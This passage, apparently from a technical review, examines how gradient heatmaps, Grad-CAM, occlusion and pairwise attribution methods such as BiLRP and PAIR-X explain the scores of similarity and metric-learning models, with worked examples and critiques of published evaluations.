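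A similar problem occurs inside transformers at LayerNorm, a layer that centres a set of activations and divides them by their spread. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake et al., 2022) proves that Gradient × Input keeps only a fraction ε/(ε + Var) of the total relevance as it passes back through this layer, where Var is the variance of the activations and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If ε is 1% of the variance, about 99% of the relevance disappears. Ali, Schnake and colleagues call this "relevance collapse", and it can affect a transformer encoder even when the final comparison is a dot product.

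They fix this by treating the divisor as a constant when computing the explanation. The same method works for cosine similarity. If the two embedding lengths are held constant, Gradient × Input returns the row sums of the dot product divided by both lengths.

| Feature of x | Gradient × Input, dot product | Gradient × Input, cosine | Cosine with lengths frozen | Change in cosine if deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
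| 1 | 8 | −0.063 | 0.506 | +0.041 |
| 2 | 7 | 0.063 | 0.443 | −0.149 |
| Sum | 15 | 0 | 0.949 | |

The frozen version's scores add up to the cosine, but they give the larger share to feature 1, whose removal would improve the match. This is because freezing the lengths attributes only the dot product inside the cosine. Predicting how deletion changes the cosine itself requires deleting the feature and running the model again.

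### A blank map for a perfect match

When two embeddings point the same way, their cosine is at its maximum of 1. A smooth function has zero slope at a maximum, so the gradient is zero and so is every pixel's score. For example, when a = b = (3, 1), the bracket in the formula above is â − â = 0. This can also happen when the inputs differ. Images A, B, C and D from the earlier pooling example all have the pooled vector (1, 1), so A's cosine with each of the others is 1 and its gradient map is blank in all three comparisons. The dot-product map, by contrast, marked both of A's regions.

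The gradient is also small for near-perfect matches. Draganov, Vadgama and colleagues (2025), in *On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning*, give its length as the sine of the angle between the embeddings divided by the length of the embedding. At 10° the cosine is 0.985 and the sine is 0.174. At 60° the cosine falls to 0.5 but the sine rises to 0.866, so an embedding of the same length gets a gradient about five times as large. This is reasonable in training, because a pair that already matches needs little correction. But the gradient points towards what x still lacks, so the map is better suited to showing how to improve the match than to showing what produced it.

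Scaling each heatmap to its own maximum hides the problem, because a map whose values are all near zero gets the same bright red as any other. When the two inputs match exactly, the colours may come from rounding errors.

Squared Euclidean distance has this defect too, because its gradient with respect to a is 2(a − b), which is zero when the embeddings are identical. In a face-verification system that uses this distance, gradient maps would therefore be blankest for the most confident matches. Treating the embedding lengths in cosine similarity as constants avoids the blank map, because the entries for a perfect match then add up to 1.

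### Gradient noise is a separate problem

Gradient maps of deep networks often look speckled, though this does not explain all the problems above. Eberle and colleagues attribute the speckle to a shattering effect, in which gradients become larger, more variable and less informative with every layer. Hamilton and colleagues argue that pixel-level integrated gradients do poorly on image search partly because a well-trained network hardly reacts to tiny changes in single pixels, so its gradients there carry little information.

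Better first-order methods can help with both. LRP with a positive γ damps the large cancelling terms, as in the small example above. Masking whole regions avoids relying on infinitesimal changes. For transformers, Ali and colleagues freeze the attention weights and the LayerNorm divisor, which requires a few code changes but no extra computing time. Their version beat existing methods in most tests on text, images and molecules. The tested models took only one input, but the technique could also be used on a similarity model with the partner fixed.

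None of these methods recovers the matches, because even perfect denoising would give only the exact row sums of the pair matrix. The linear encoder's gradient is exact and the same everywhere, so its map (8, 7) has no noise, but infinitely many pair matrices have those row sums.

Pair matrices can also be noisy. Hessian × Product, for example, is built from Gradient × Input maps of the individual embedding coordinates, so it inherits their noise. Eberle and colleagues saw this in a network trained to count matching digits in two sequences, where Hessian × Product found most of the matches but added spurious negative entries. BiLRP with γ = 0.09 reduced these entries considerably.

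### A current example

*A Paragraph is Worth a Thousand Captions*, the 2026 paper on image–text search, still draws plain gradient maps of cosine similarity. For each pixel, it takes the absolute value of the derivative in each colour channel and keeps the largest, then blurs the map and rescales it to run from 0 to 1. The examples are four photographs with long descriptions, each run through five models.

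The two cosine failures matter little here. The maps don't multiply by the pixel values, so their entries need not cancel, and the absolute value would hide any cancellation. On long descriptions, the original BLIP model that the paper starts from gives matching pairs an average cosine of 0.49, and the fine-tuned version in the examples reaches about 0.6. Both values are far enough below 1 that the cosine still has plenty of slope.

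The maps can show where a small change to the photograph would affect the score most. In a picture of a toy-like truck with huge wheels, the bright areas cover the flame-painted body and the tyre marks around it, both of which the description mentions. The paper concludes that all five models draw on several regions instead of one dominant object. That seems plausible, but four examples are weak evidence, and some of the breadth comes from the blur, which spreads a single bright pixel into a spot about 26 pixels wide at half its peak brightness. The paper presents the maps mainly as illustration.

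The heatmaps can't show whether a model connected the word "flame" with the flame painted on the truck, because the whole description enters the gradient as a single vector (256 numbers in BLIP). Two models could produce the same heatmap even if one connected "red" with the painted flame and the other connected it with the red lettering on the front of the truck. Taking absolute values also removes the sign, so a pixel that counts against the match can be as bright as one that counts for it. And because each map is scaled to its own range, a patch that is brighter in one model's map isn't necessarily one where that model was more sensitive.

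## Heatmaps built for Siamese and metric-learning networks

Most heatmap software starts from a class score, which a metric-learning network doesn't produce. Researchers have therefore built heatmap methods for these networks, mostly since 2019. The methods differ in which number they explain and in how they use the other image in the pair. Usually they represent that image as a single vector or score, which merges its regions before the method assigns importance to any location.

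### Splitting a pooled embedding by location

The heatmap of Stylianou and colleagues, described earlier, compares each location in one image with the other image's pooled embedding. It uses only the activations just before and after the pooling layer, and no gradients.

Earlier tools drew boxes around the regions behind the ten embedding coordinates that contributed most to a match. Stylianou and colleagues tested 1,000 random same-class pairs on a face network with 512 coordinates and found that the top ten accounted for less than 30% of the similarity on average. That may be a large share for 2% of the coordinates, but it leaves out most of the score. The values in the new heatmap add up to the full score.

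These maps are good at showing what a network has learned to use. During training, the maps for one landmark scene focused largely on the skyline after 5,000 steps, while those from a hotel-room network did not focus on the headboard until about 50,000. Summing a picture's maps over all the other pictures of its class also shows which parts are typical of the class, such as the clock on a building's façade.

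Zhu, Yang and Chen (2019), in *Visual Explanation for Deep Metric Learning*, expand both pooled vectors instead of one. Write Q(i, j) for the vector at row i and column j of the query's last convolutional layer, and R(x, y) for the vector at row x and column y of the retrieved image's. With average pooling, the cosine similarity is

S = (1/Z) Σ Q(i, j) · R(x, y),

where the sum runs over all four indices and Z multiplies the two numbers of locations by the two embedding lengths. The terms form a pair matrix. Fixing one query location and letting x and y vary gives a heatmap of the retrieved image for that location alone, which Zhu and colleagues call a point-specific map.

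They also draw an "overall map" of each image. The query's map sums each location's terms over x and y, which gives Q(i, j) · Σ R(x, y) and no longer shows which locations in the other image it matched. This is the heatmap of Stylianou and colleagues, up to a constant factor.

Zhu and colleagues use a pair of face photographs to show what overall maps can hide. The overall map of the query highlights the eyes and the mouth, but the map of the retrieved face highlights only the eyes. The point-specific map for the retrieved mouth shows a strong response at the query's mouth, but this response is weak compared with the total for the eyes. A reader with only the overall maps might conclude that the query's mouth had matched something other than a mouth. Point-specific maps also did better than overall maps in a test of estimating the orientation of aerial photographs.

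Some tasks need only the row sums. Stylianou and colleagues search for a particular part of a picture, such as a landmark's archway, by adding up the heatmap inside a box on the query and re-ranking the database by that total. Zhu and colleagues compare the vector of one query location directly with the stored embeddings, so nothing in the database has to be recomputed. For a chosen part of a face, human raters preferred this method's results in 57.5% of comparisons and those of an ordinary whole-image search in 28.0%. For photographs of people, the figures were 47.5% and 31.2%. The ordinary search is fairly easy to beat here, because it doesn't take into account which part the user wants.

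But the row sum can't explain why such a search fails. When Zhu and colleagues searched for a person's shoes, the sixth image returned contained no shoes. The point-specific map showed that the shoes had matched a purse, possibly because both were red.

### Max pooling, dense layers and biases

Max pooling keeps only the largest activation in each channel, so the locations no longer contribute equally. Zhu and colleagues use a mask M that is 1 at the location of each channel's maximum and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying the activations by this mask and summing over locations gives the max-pooled vector, so the same expansion works on the masked activations. Stylianou and colleagues use nearly the same method, but divide the value equally among locations that tie for the maximum.

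With the mask, each channel contributes to only one pair of locations, the locations of its maximum in each image. If a channel peaks at 5 on one bird's beak and at 4 on the other's, it adds 20 to the beak–beak entry of the dot product. Unlike in an average-pooling network, you can't use this entry to predict how much the dot product would change if the beak disappeared. If the next-highest activation in the first image is 4.9, the channel's contribution falls only from 20 to 19.6.

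Many networks also have a dense layer after the convolutional part. If this layer applies separate weights to each location, let uᵢ be what location i of the query adds to the embedding and vⱼ what location j of the partner adds. With biases β and β′, the dot product becomes

(Σᵢ uᵢ + β) · (Σⱼ vⱼ + β′) = Σᵢ Σⱼ uᵢ · vⱼ + Σᵢ uᵢ · β′ + Σⱼ vⱼ · β + β · β′.

The double sum is the pair matrix, the next two terms are the main effects of the query and the partner, and the last is a constant. Zhu and colleagues therefore offer the overall map in two versions, with and without the image's own main effect. The version that includes it mixes image regions that matched the partner with regions that would have raised the score for any partner.

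For ReLU layers they use another mask that records which units are active for the given input, and for other nonlinear layers they use a first-order approximation. Hamilton and colleagues point out that this amounts to explaining a linear approximation of the network. An explanation that is exact for that approximation can still mispredict the effect of a large change to the image.

### Grad-CAM on a similarity score

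Grad-CAM gives each channel a single weight, its gradient averaged over all locations, and usually sets negative values in the finished map to zero. When the score is the similarity between two inputs, the gradient used to map one input depends on the other only through its complete embedding.

Grad-CAM averages the gradient over all locations. In an average-pooling network, this has no effect because the gradient is the same at every location, so Grad-CAM on a dot product gives the overall map up to a constant factor. The averaging changes the result if the gradient varies by location. This happens in networks that use max pooling and in those with a dense layer that has separate weights for each location, as in many face-recognition networks.

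Suppose a channel has an activation of 5 on the left of an image and 1 on the right, and the score rises by 1 per unit of activation on the right but doesn't depend on the left. Multiplying each activation by its own gradient gives 0 for the left and 1 for the right. Grad-CAM averages the gradients to 0.5 and gives 2.5 for the left and 0.5 for the right, so the side with no influence looks five times as important.

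Hamilton and colleagues apply Grad-CAM to a similarity function that discards the left half of one image's feature map before pooling, and the heatmap still highlights parts of that half. They also prove that Grad-CAM equals a one-step approximation of integrated gradients only if the gradient is the same at every location. Their replacement applies integrated gradients to the feature map and gives the unused half a score of zero, but it takes on the order of a hundred network evaluations. Zhu and colleagues propose a fix that needs less computation. They multiply each activation by its own gradient instead of averaging the gradients across locations, which recovers their decomposition for max pooling and for dense layers.

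The cancellation that affects Gradient × Input on cosine similarity also affects Grad-CAM, even with average pooling. For example, a query might have two regions, a bird with the vector (4, 2) and background with the vector (0, 1), while its partner has the pooled vector (3, 4). Sum pooling gives the query the embedding (4, 3), so the cosine similarity is 24/25 = 0.96.

| Region | Share of the cosine, lengths held constant | Grad-CAM on the cosine, before zeroing | Change in cosine if deleted |
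|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 0.80 | −0.045 | −0.16 |
| Background | 0.16 | 0.045 | −0.07 |

The bird contributes most of the similarity score, and deleting it lowers the score the most. But the Grad-CAM heatmap shows only the background. The query's embedding already has too much of the first coordinate for a perfect match, and all of that coordinate comes from the bird, so the bird gets negative values, which Grad-CAM sets to zero.

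Zhu and colleagues describe the visible effect as scattering. They trace it to the derivative of the normalised embedding e/‖e‖, whose diagonal entries, (1 − eᵢ²/‖e‖²)/‖e‖, are smallest for the dominant coordinates. The strongest features therefore get less weight, and weaker ones spread over the map. The off-diagonal entries also matter, because without them the two Grad-CAM values in the table would not cancel. Taking the gradient of the dot product before normalisation avoids the problem, and it greatly improved Grad-CAM's scores when Zhu and colleagues used the maps to locate birds.

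### Maps of a single image

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting Grad-CAM for Embedding Networks*, wanted a heatmap for one image with no partner at all. At test time there is then no similarity score to differentiate, so they borrow the channel weights from training images:

1. For each training image, they sample 50 triplets in which that image is the anchor and the triplet loss isn't zero.
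2. They compute Grad-CAM's channel weights from the gradient of the loss, average them over the 50 triplets and keep the 50 largest of 2,048.
3. They store these weights together with the image's embedding.
4. For a new image, they find the training image with the nearest embedding and apply its weights to the new image's activations.

The method is fast at test time because it needs no gradients at that stage. Averaging and selecting channels also made the maps more focused. On photographs of birds, 62% of the heat fell inside the bird's bounding box with a single triplet, 64% with 50 triplets and 76% after channel selection. The database can also be small, since replacing the training images with 50 cluster centres lowered the share only from 76% to 75%.

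The result retains little information about the other images in each triplet. For an anchor a, a matching image p and a non-matching image n, the loss contains ‖a − p‖² − ‖a − n‖², whose gradient with respect to a is 2(n − p). This single vector combines all the regions of both images, and the method then averages 50 such gradients.

The sign of the gradient is also a problem. Moving the anchor's embedding in the direction n − p increases the loss, and the formula in the paper has no minus sign, so the largest weights go to channels that would make the anchor more like the wrong bird. The maps still mostly highlight the bird, perhaps because the features that distinguish two species and those that confuse them are both on its body. But a bright region in such a map is not good evidence of what made two images match.

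*Generalizing GradCAM for Embedding Networks* (Bachhawat, 2024) gets similar results without triplets or a database. It applies Grad-CAM to the dot product of the image's unnormalised embedding and a fixed vector, which is either the normalised average embedding of a class or the image's own normalised embedding. For an average-pooling network, the class version is essentially the class map of Stylianou and colleagues. The other version explains the embedding's length, since that is the dot product of an embedding with its own direction. This can show which parts of a picture the network responds to strongly, but it doesn't explain any particular match.

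### Weighting features by how closely they agree

Zheng, Karanam and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Visually Explaining Similarity Models*, object that Chen and colleagues' borrowed weights explain the nearest training images and not the images being compared. Their own method computes the weights from the embeddings of the actual triplet. For embeddings a, p and n of length one, each coordinate gets the weight

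w = (1 − |a − p|) × |a − n|.

The weight on each embedding coordinate is large where the anchor is close to the matching image and far from the non-matching one. The method scores each image by the weighted sum of its own coordinates, then runs Grad-CAM on that score to produce one heatmap for each of the three images. For a matching pair in a Siamese network, the weight is 1 − |a − p|, where a and p are the two images' values at that coordinate.

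This weight varies little across the coordinates of a long embedding. Two unit-length embeddings with 512 coordinates and a cosine of 0.5 have a squared distance of 1, so a typical coordinate differs by about 1/√512 = 0.044. The weights then average at least 0.95, and the score is close to an unweighted sum of the image's own coordinates. A different matching image would barely change the map. In a triplet, the weighting depends mostly on the non-matching image, because |a − n| varies much more across coordinates in relative terms.

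Zheng and colleagues present their maps as highlighting corresponding regions, and in many of their examples both maps fall on the birds' heads or on the same part of a car. But the method never compares a region of one image with a region of the other, so the reader has to make the connection. The maps are more clearly useful in training. Zheng and colleagues mask the highlighted regions and train the network until the masked images no longer reveal which pair matches, which pushes the network to find all the relevant regions. For a triplet network on the bird photographs, this raised the share of queries with a correct top result from 66.4% to 68.3%.

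A more recent method works with channels in a similar way. Liao, Akpudo and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Explanation via Similar Feature Activation for Metric Learning*, compare the two images' pooled values in every channel. If dₙ is the squared difference in channel n, the weight after rescaling works out as

(d_max − dₙ) / (d_max − d_min),

so the channel with the closest values gets 1 and the one with the largest difference gets 0. The heatmap is the weighted sum of one image's channels. The partner contributes a single pooled value per channel, with no information about where in the partner it came from.

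The method is simple, needs no gradients and works for Euclidean distance as well as cosine similarity. Liao and colleagues seem too strict in treating the decomposition by Zhu and colleagues as unusable with Euclidean distance, because the squared distance contains the term −2a·b, which splits into pairs of locations in the usual way.

Liao and colleagues also argue that a channel's weight rises with its contribution to the cosine. This is true only if the sum of the squares of its two values stays the same. A channel with normalised values of 0.8 and 0.6 contributes 0.48 to the cosine, and one with 0.1 and 0.1 contributes 0.01, but the second gets the higher weight because its values are identical. The activations partly make up for this, since a weakly active channel adds little heat to the map. Still, the map shows where channels with similar totals are active and does not divide the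 similarity score among locations.

### Hiding part of one image

An occlusion map is made by hiding part of one image, rerunning the model and recording how far the similarity falls, so it doesn't require access to the network's layers. Hamilton and colleagues describe a version that slides a square over the query, measures the increase in distance to the retrieved image at each position, and gives each pixel the average over the squares that covered it. (Their formula takes a minimum with zero, which would keep only the decreases, but their description requires a maximum.) With a 20-pixel square moving 3 pixels at a time, a 224-pixel image needs about 4,800 runs.

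An occlusion map measures the actual change in the score, including any change in the embedding's length, so it avoids the cancellation that affects Grad-CAM on cosine similarity. But it can miss redundant evidence. If either of two wheels is enough to produce a match, hiding one barely changes the score, so both look unimportant.

*CheXtriev* (Akash, Tadanki and Sivaswamy, 2024) uses occlusion in a system that retrieves chest X-rays similar to a patient's. It hides 18 anatomical regions of the retrieved image one at a time, rather than sliding a square across it, and records the cosine with the query each time. This takes only 18 extra runs, and the regions have names radiologists know, such as the heart's outline, the trachea and the zones of each lung. The drops in cosine don't add up to the score because the regions overlap, with each lung counted both as a whole and as separate zones.

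In the example they show, the query X-ray has an enlarged heart outline. The first three retrieved X-rays have the same finding, and their maps highlight the heart. The fourth doesn't have it, and its map is spread over the lungs. A diffuse map might therefore indicate a bad match, but one query isn't enough to establish that, and Akash and colleagues call the analysis preliminary. The maps also don't show which part of the query the retrieved heart matched. The query's heart is the obvious guess, but the maps can't confirm it because the calculation uses only the query's finished embedding.

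Plummer, Vasileva and colleagues (2019), in *Why do These Match?*, pair the heatmap with an attribute that helps explain the match. A photograph of a necklace on a plain background may match one of a ring because both are golden, but highlighting the whole necklace doesn't show that color is the reason. Their system, SANE, makes a saliency map of the query image by hiding parts of it while keeping the reference image fixed. It then ranks attributes such as "golden" or "striped" by a weighted sum of three numbers: how confidently a classifier detects the attribute in the query, how well the attribute's location agrees with the saliency map, and how much the attribute generally matters to the similarity model. Only the agreement with the saliency map depends on the reference image.

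SANE's attributes seem to help people more than the heatmaps do. In a user study with 59 people, participants guessed which of two images the model had scored as the better match for a third. On fashion photographs, they were right 66.0% of the time with no explanation, 56.7% with heatmaps and 68.9% with attributes, yet everyone who saw the heatmaps called them helpful. On animal photographs, the figures were 42.0%, 53.8% and 61.3%. Each question got only one to four answers per type of explanation, so the smaller differences could easily be chance. But the fashion result is a reason not to judge heatmaps by how helpful people find them.

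Plummer and colleagues also tried hiding parts of both images, but mostly got better maps when they left the reference image unchanged. In their example, two garments count as similar if both have a special button or neither does, so hiding one button lowers the similarity but hiding both leaves it high. A heatmap can't represent both results because it gives the button a single score, whereas a pair matrix has a button–button entry that records the difference between the joint effect and the two separate effects.

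Their other objection is the amount of computation. They count N × M runs of the model for N altered versions of one image and M of the other. But a Siamese network encodes each image separately, so it needs only N + M encoder runs, followed by N × M fast comparisons of embeddings. Two chest X-rays with 18 regions each give 19 versions per image, including the unaltered one, so they require 38 encoder runs and 361 cosine similarities.

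## Tests of whether the maps show which regions match

Few experiments have measured how much a reader loses in practice by having heatmaps instead of pair scores, but two come close. Zhu and colleagues used both kinds of map to estimate the angle of a rotated aerial photograph, and Baniecki and colleagues tested whether explanations of CLIP connect each word of a caption to the right picture. Pair scores did better in both tests, but the margin was small in the first, and the scoring rule in the second made a large margin almost certain.

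### A mouth that one map leaves out

In the face photographs from the previous section, the query's heatmap marks the eyes and the mouth. The other face's heatmap marks only the eyes, even though the mouths match too. The following invented numbers would produce maps like these.

| | Other face's eyes | Other face's mouth | Query's map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query's eyes | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Query's mouth | 3 | 2 | 5 |
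| Other face's map | 8 | 2 | 10 |

The mouths contribute 2 points to the score here. If the rows were (3, 2) and (5, 0) instead, neither map would change, but the mouths would contribute nothing. As long as no entry is negative, the maps are consistent with any contribution from 0 to 2. This means the query's mouth gets at least 3 of its 5 points from the other face's eyes, so a reader who assumed that a bright mouth matched a mouth would be mostly wrong.

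The point-specific map from Zhu and colleagues settles the question for the real photographs. But these photographs are only one pair, picked to illustrate the method, so we can't tell how common such cases are.

### Estimating a rotation from matched regions

The orientation test is much larger, with 8,884 test pairs from CVUSA, a dataset of street-level panoramas and aerial photographs of the same places. Each aerial photograph is centred on the panorama's position, so a direction in the panorama corresponds to an angle in the aerial view. Zhu and colleagues trained a Siamese network to match the two views and rotated the aerial photographs at random during training. The network never learned to output an angle, so any estimate of the rotation has to come from the regions it matched.

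To estimate the rotation from the two overall maps, they subtracted the angle of the brightest pixel in the panorama from the angle of the brightest pixel in the aerial photograph. In their worked example, the true rotation is 30°, but these pixels are at 90.2° and 302.1°, which gives an estimate of 211.9°. The pairwise estimate uses the same panorama pixel with the aerial map computed for that pixel alone. That map is brightest at 122.1°, so the estimate is 31.9°, less than 2° off.

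The first estimate points almost exactly backwards. Both maps in the example concentrate on roads. A road through the centre of an aerial photograph leaves it in two opposite directions that look much the same, so the two brightest pixels can easily land on opposite arms of the road. Zhu and colleagues report that when either method fails, its estimate tends to be off by about 180° for this reason.

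The reason the pairwise map fails this way is less clear. The map fixes one road pixel in the panorama, but that pixel may match both arms about equally well, so that a slight difference decides which arm is brighter. The map could then accurately describe a network that can't distinguish the arms. The test still counts this as an error because it compares the maps with the true rotation, not with the network's calculation.

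Across all test pairs, the pairwise estimate was within 3.5° of the true rotation more than 16% of the time, while the estimate from the overall maps was that close less than 12% of the time. A random guess would succeed about 2% of the time. With nearly 9,000 pairs, the gap between the two methods is too large to be sampling noise, but it amounts to only a few hundred pairs. The better method is still off by more than 3.5° about five times out of six. Some of these errors probably occur because the maps are coarse, since Zhu and colleagues enlarge them from the network's last convolutional layer by interpolation.

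Using more of each overall map might also narrow the gap, because taking a single pixel discards most of the map's information. One could instead add up the heat in every direction on each map, then rotate one profile against the other until they line up best. This would need no pair scores, although it would also go wrong on a symmetrical road.

### Connecting words to pictures

Baniecki and colleagues built composites of four ImageNet photographs, for example a banana, a cat, a tractor and a ball. They paired each composite with text that named one, two, three or all four of the objects, changing only the text and keeping the photographs in place. They used ten combinations of objects with 50 composites each, which gave 500 tests for each number of named objects.

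An explanation should link the word "cat" to the patches of the cat photograph. Positive values between a word and its own photograph therefore count as correct, as do negative values between a word and the other photographs. The score is the total magnitude of the correct values divided by the total magnitude of all values, so a perfect explanation scores 1.

The table compares two methods that give a map for each input with two that give pair scores. Grad-ECLIP is a gradient-based heatmap method for CLIP. FIxLIP is Baniecki and colleagues' own method, used here in its Shapley interaction version. XCLIP is their name for Moeller and colleagues' method. The second column gives a calculated limit, explained below.

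| Objects named | Limit for one positive map copied to every word | Grad-ECLIP | Shapley values | FIxLIP | XCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.86 | 0.92 |

Taken at face value, the results show that the per-input maps get much worse as the text gets longer, while the pair scores stay about the same or improve. Baniecki and colleagues conclude that first-order methods fail a basic sanity check.

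The scoring formula needs a value for every word-patch pair, which a per-input map doesn't have. The paper's stated rule is to set all pair scores to zero for such methods. The formula then becomes zero divided by zero, so this rule can't have produced the published 0.28 or 0.37. The appendix gives a worked example for pair scores and lists the photographs, but it doesn't explain how methods without pair scores were graded.

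The most likely procedure is to give every word a copy of the image's heatmap, which would largely determine the score. Suppose all the values in the map are positive and the text names a cat and a banana. Heat on the cat photograph is then right for "cat" but wrong for "banana", so even a perfect map can't score above 0.5. With three words the limit is 0.33. With four words, every photograph is named in the text, so heat anywhere is right for one word and wrong for three, and the score is always exactly 0.25.

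Negative values can raise the score above these limits. When the text names all four objects, a negative patch counts as wrong for one word and right for the other three. Shapley values' score of 0.37 would then mean only that about 24% of the map's total weight was negative, whichever photographs it fell on. As this reading predicts, Grad-ECLIP's scores stay close to the limits for positive maps when the text names two or more objects. However, its 0.28 is slightly too high for a purely positive map, so the actual procedure may have differed in some detail.

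The comparison with chance is also questionable. Baniecki and colleagues give 0.25 as the score of a random method. That is correct if the values are all positive and spread evenly over the composite, but values with random signs would score 0.5, because a quarter of the positive values and three quarters of the negative ones would count as correct. Shapley values with four objects score between 0.25 and 0.5.

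So the falling scores mostly confirm the arithmetic. The high scores of the pair methods are more informative because the definition doesn't guarantee them. They suggest that CLIP responds to "cat" mainly through the cat photograph and that both methods can detect this. But these scores depend on the model as well as the explanation. With four objects, FIxLIP scored 0.85 on CLIP and 0.89 on SigLIP-2, a newer model of similar size, though the SigLIP-2 score leaves out some of the combinations.

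The fairest comparison is the row with one named object, where a per-input map can in principle score 1. Grad-ECLIP and Shapley values score close to XCLIP there, and FIxLIP is clearly ahead. On a version of CLIP with smaller patches, Grad-ECLIP scored 0.72, XCLIP 0.73 and FIxLIP 0.76. Judging by this row, running Grad-ECLIP four times, with one of the words as the text each time, would probably score about 0.7 instead of 0.28. That is still below the pair methods, but most of the apparent drop comes from using one map for all four words.

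### Which shortcuts need pair scores

A more practical test of pair scores is whether they reveal shortcuts that heatmaps would miss. Baniecki and colleagues show a photograph whose caption mentions a doll and two parking meters. The strongest interaction was between the word "doll" and an image patch containing the printed word "dollar". They comment that the model could be called right for the wrong reasons, since it seems to have matched "doll" to a similarly spelled word rather than to the toy.

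The example from Eberle and colleagues uses a similarity model built on VGG-16. The model gave a high score to two photographs that each show a large animal. BiLRP attributed the score to a small white calf at the right of the first photograph, rather than to the large animals a person would expect to explain it.

Neither paper ran a per-input map on its example as a control, so we don't know what a reader with only heatmaps would have missed. In the calf example, they would probably have missed little. Apart from the effect of biases, an LRP heatmap of the first photograph would contain the row sums of the BiLRP matrix, so it should also have highlighted the calf, which was the surprise. The BiLRP matrix adds what the calf matched in the second photograph.

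Eberle and colleagues also found two other surprises when they compared nearby frames of sports videos. Part of the similarity came from a corner flag behind a footballer in one clip and from a small red object in the grass near a golfer in another. A heatmap of either frame would probably have highlighted these objects too.

The doll example is a better argument for pair scores. A heatmap of the photograph might have highlighted the lettering, but a reader could easily have attributed this to the parking meters, where a printed price would be unremarkable. The link to "doll" makes the patch suspicious. This is still only one example, and painting out the lettering and scoring the pair again would be a stronger test than looking at the explanation.

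Eberle and colleagues give an even clearer example using scanned astronomical tables from early printed textbooks. They built a network to recognise two tables as similar if they contained the same numbers. The network detects digits, combines neighbouring digits into pairs from 00 to 99, and counts how often each pair occurs on the page. They then compared it with VGG-16 on two tables with identical content.

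BiLRP showed that the purpose-built network matched identical digits even when they were in different places on the page. VGG-16 did not distinguish between different digits, and part of its score came from the table borders. A heatmap would probably have exposed the borders. But both networks respond to digits all over both tables, so heatmaps could look reasonable even for a model that matches every number with every other number, and only the pair scores show whether a 36 matched another 36. Eberle and colleagues point out that they needed only one pair of tables to see the difference between the networks, whereas a comparison based on scores alone would have needed far more data.

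Zhu and colleagues compared the two kinds of map on one failure, the shoe search that returned a purse. The map for the shoes alone was enough to explain the result, but the overall map, which highlighted three regions of the query, was not.

### Whether people prefer pair explanations

The closest recent comparison with human judges comes from wildlife research, where ecologists identify individual animals by their spots, stripes or fins. Older software drew lines between matching patches in two photographs, so an expert could check each match. For *Pairwise Matching of Intermediate Representations for Fine-grained Explainability*, Shrack, Haucke and colleagues (2025) interviewed giraffe specialists, who said that they lost this aid in the switch to deep networks and that checking became slower. A Grad-CAM heatmap might highlight the whole side of a giraffe, which doesn't help distinguish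 one giraffe from another.

Shrack and colleagues' method, PAIR-X, restores the lines between matching locations. It compares the feature vectors at each location in an intermediate layer and keeps a match only if the two locations are each other's nearest neighbours. It then ranks the matches by relevance, draws the top 20 or so, and traces them back to the pixels in different colours. The animal experts they interviewed all agreed that this was better than existing explanations.

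That is encouraging but fairly weak evidence. The experts gave opinions, and in the study by Plummer and colleagues described earlier, people called heatmaps helpful even on photographs where their guesses had become less accurate. PAIR-X also produces finer detail than Grad-CAM, so the experts could have preferred it for that reason rather than for the pairing.

PAIR-X also doesn't divide up the similarity score the way a pair matrix does. It finds matches with the nearest-neighbour search and calculates each match's relevance by multiplying the LRP totals of its two locations. The totals come from separate maps, one for each input, so their product is high whenever both locations are important, even if for different reasons. A line between two locations therefore shows that they have similar features and that each affected the score, but not how much they contributed together.

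Shrack and colleagues also tested whether the lines provide information that the similarity score doesn't. They grouped pairs of photographs by score, so that the correct and incorrect matches in each group had similar scores. Then they used separate matching software to estimate a single change of viewpoint for each pair, and measured how well the lines fit it. Lines between two photographs of the same animal should mostly fit, while lines between different animals should be more scattered.

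Correct matches were more consistent than incorrect ones on 29 of 35 datasets (34 of animals and one of Oxford buildings). The separation between the two, where zero means none, was 0.57 for giraffes but slightly negative for dogs and lions, which have less distinctive markings. On one dataset it was −0.48, so the incorrect matches were more consistent there.

This is useful to an ecologist, who mainly wants to know whether two photographs show the same giraffe, but it is a less direct test of an explanation. If the network gives a right and a wrong match the same score, a display that separates them adds evidence from the intermediate layer, such as the layout of the spots, that the final score didn't use. The measure also needs matched points, so it can't be used to evaluate an ordinary heatmap for comparison.

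For image-text models in general, Baniecki and colleagues cite 2023 user studies by Liang and others as showing that people need to see pairwise interactions to understand complex models, but they leave the usability of their own displays to future work. Moeller and colleagues compare their pair scores with first-order maps in an example figure, not in a user study. No experiment seems to have measured people's accuracy with each kind of explanation for similarity models. The guessing task from Plummer and colleagues would suit such an experiment well if some participants saw pair scores instead of heatmaps.

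## The methods these maps were compared with

A paper that introduces an explanation method usually shows it outperforming several others. For similarity models, most of these comparisons are between one heatmap and another or one pair matrix and another, so they don't show how heatmaps compare with pair matrices.

### Counting matching digits

Eberle and colleagues built a test with a known answer. They wrote a simple model by hand that counts the matches between two random sequences of six digits, then trained a neural network to give the same counts. The network's mean squared error was about 0.001. A correct explanation of its score should link the matching digits and nothing else.

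The network receives each digit as ten numbers, so an explanation starts as a 60 × 60 table. Adding up the entries for each pair of digits reduces it to 6 × 6. A method's grade is the cosine similarity between this table and the true one, averaged over many examples. BiLRP was compared with Hessian × Product and with two methods that each square one factor of the Hessian × Product formula. "Saliency" squares the product of the two feature values, (xᵢx′ⱼ)², and "Curvature" squares the mixed second derivative of the score.

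BiLRP did best, followed by Hessian × Product, and the other two scored low.

The name "Saliency" is misleading here because the method's formula, unlike that of an ordinary saliency map, doesn't include the network. It would return the same table for a model that counts mismatches. If the lists for different digits have similar lengths, its 6 × 6 table is nearly uniform. A uniform table has a cosine similarity of √k/6 with a true table that contains k matches, or 0.33 for four matches. "Saliency" is therefore close to a control for chance, and beating it is only weak evidence that a method works.

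Hessian × Product is a stronger baseline, but it is BiLRP with γ set to zero, so comparing the two means comparing values of γ. Eberle and colleagues plot the grade against γ and find that the best value is small but above zero. If they chose their value of 0.09 from that curve, BiLRP could hardly have received a lower grade than Hessian × Product, which is the curve's point at γ = 0. Still, the improvement is unlikely to be a fluke, because there was only one number to tune and there were many random sequences.

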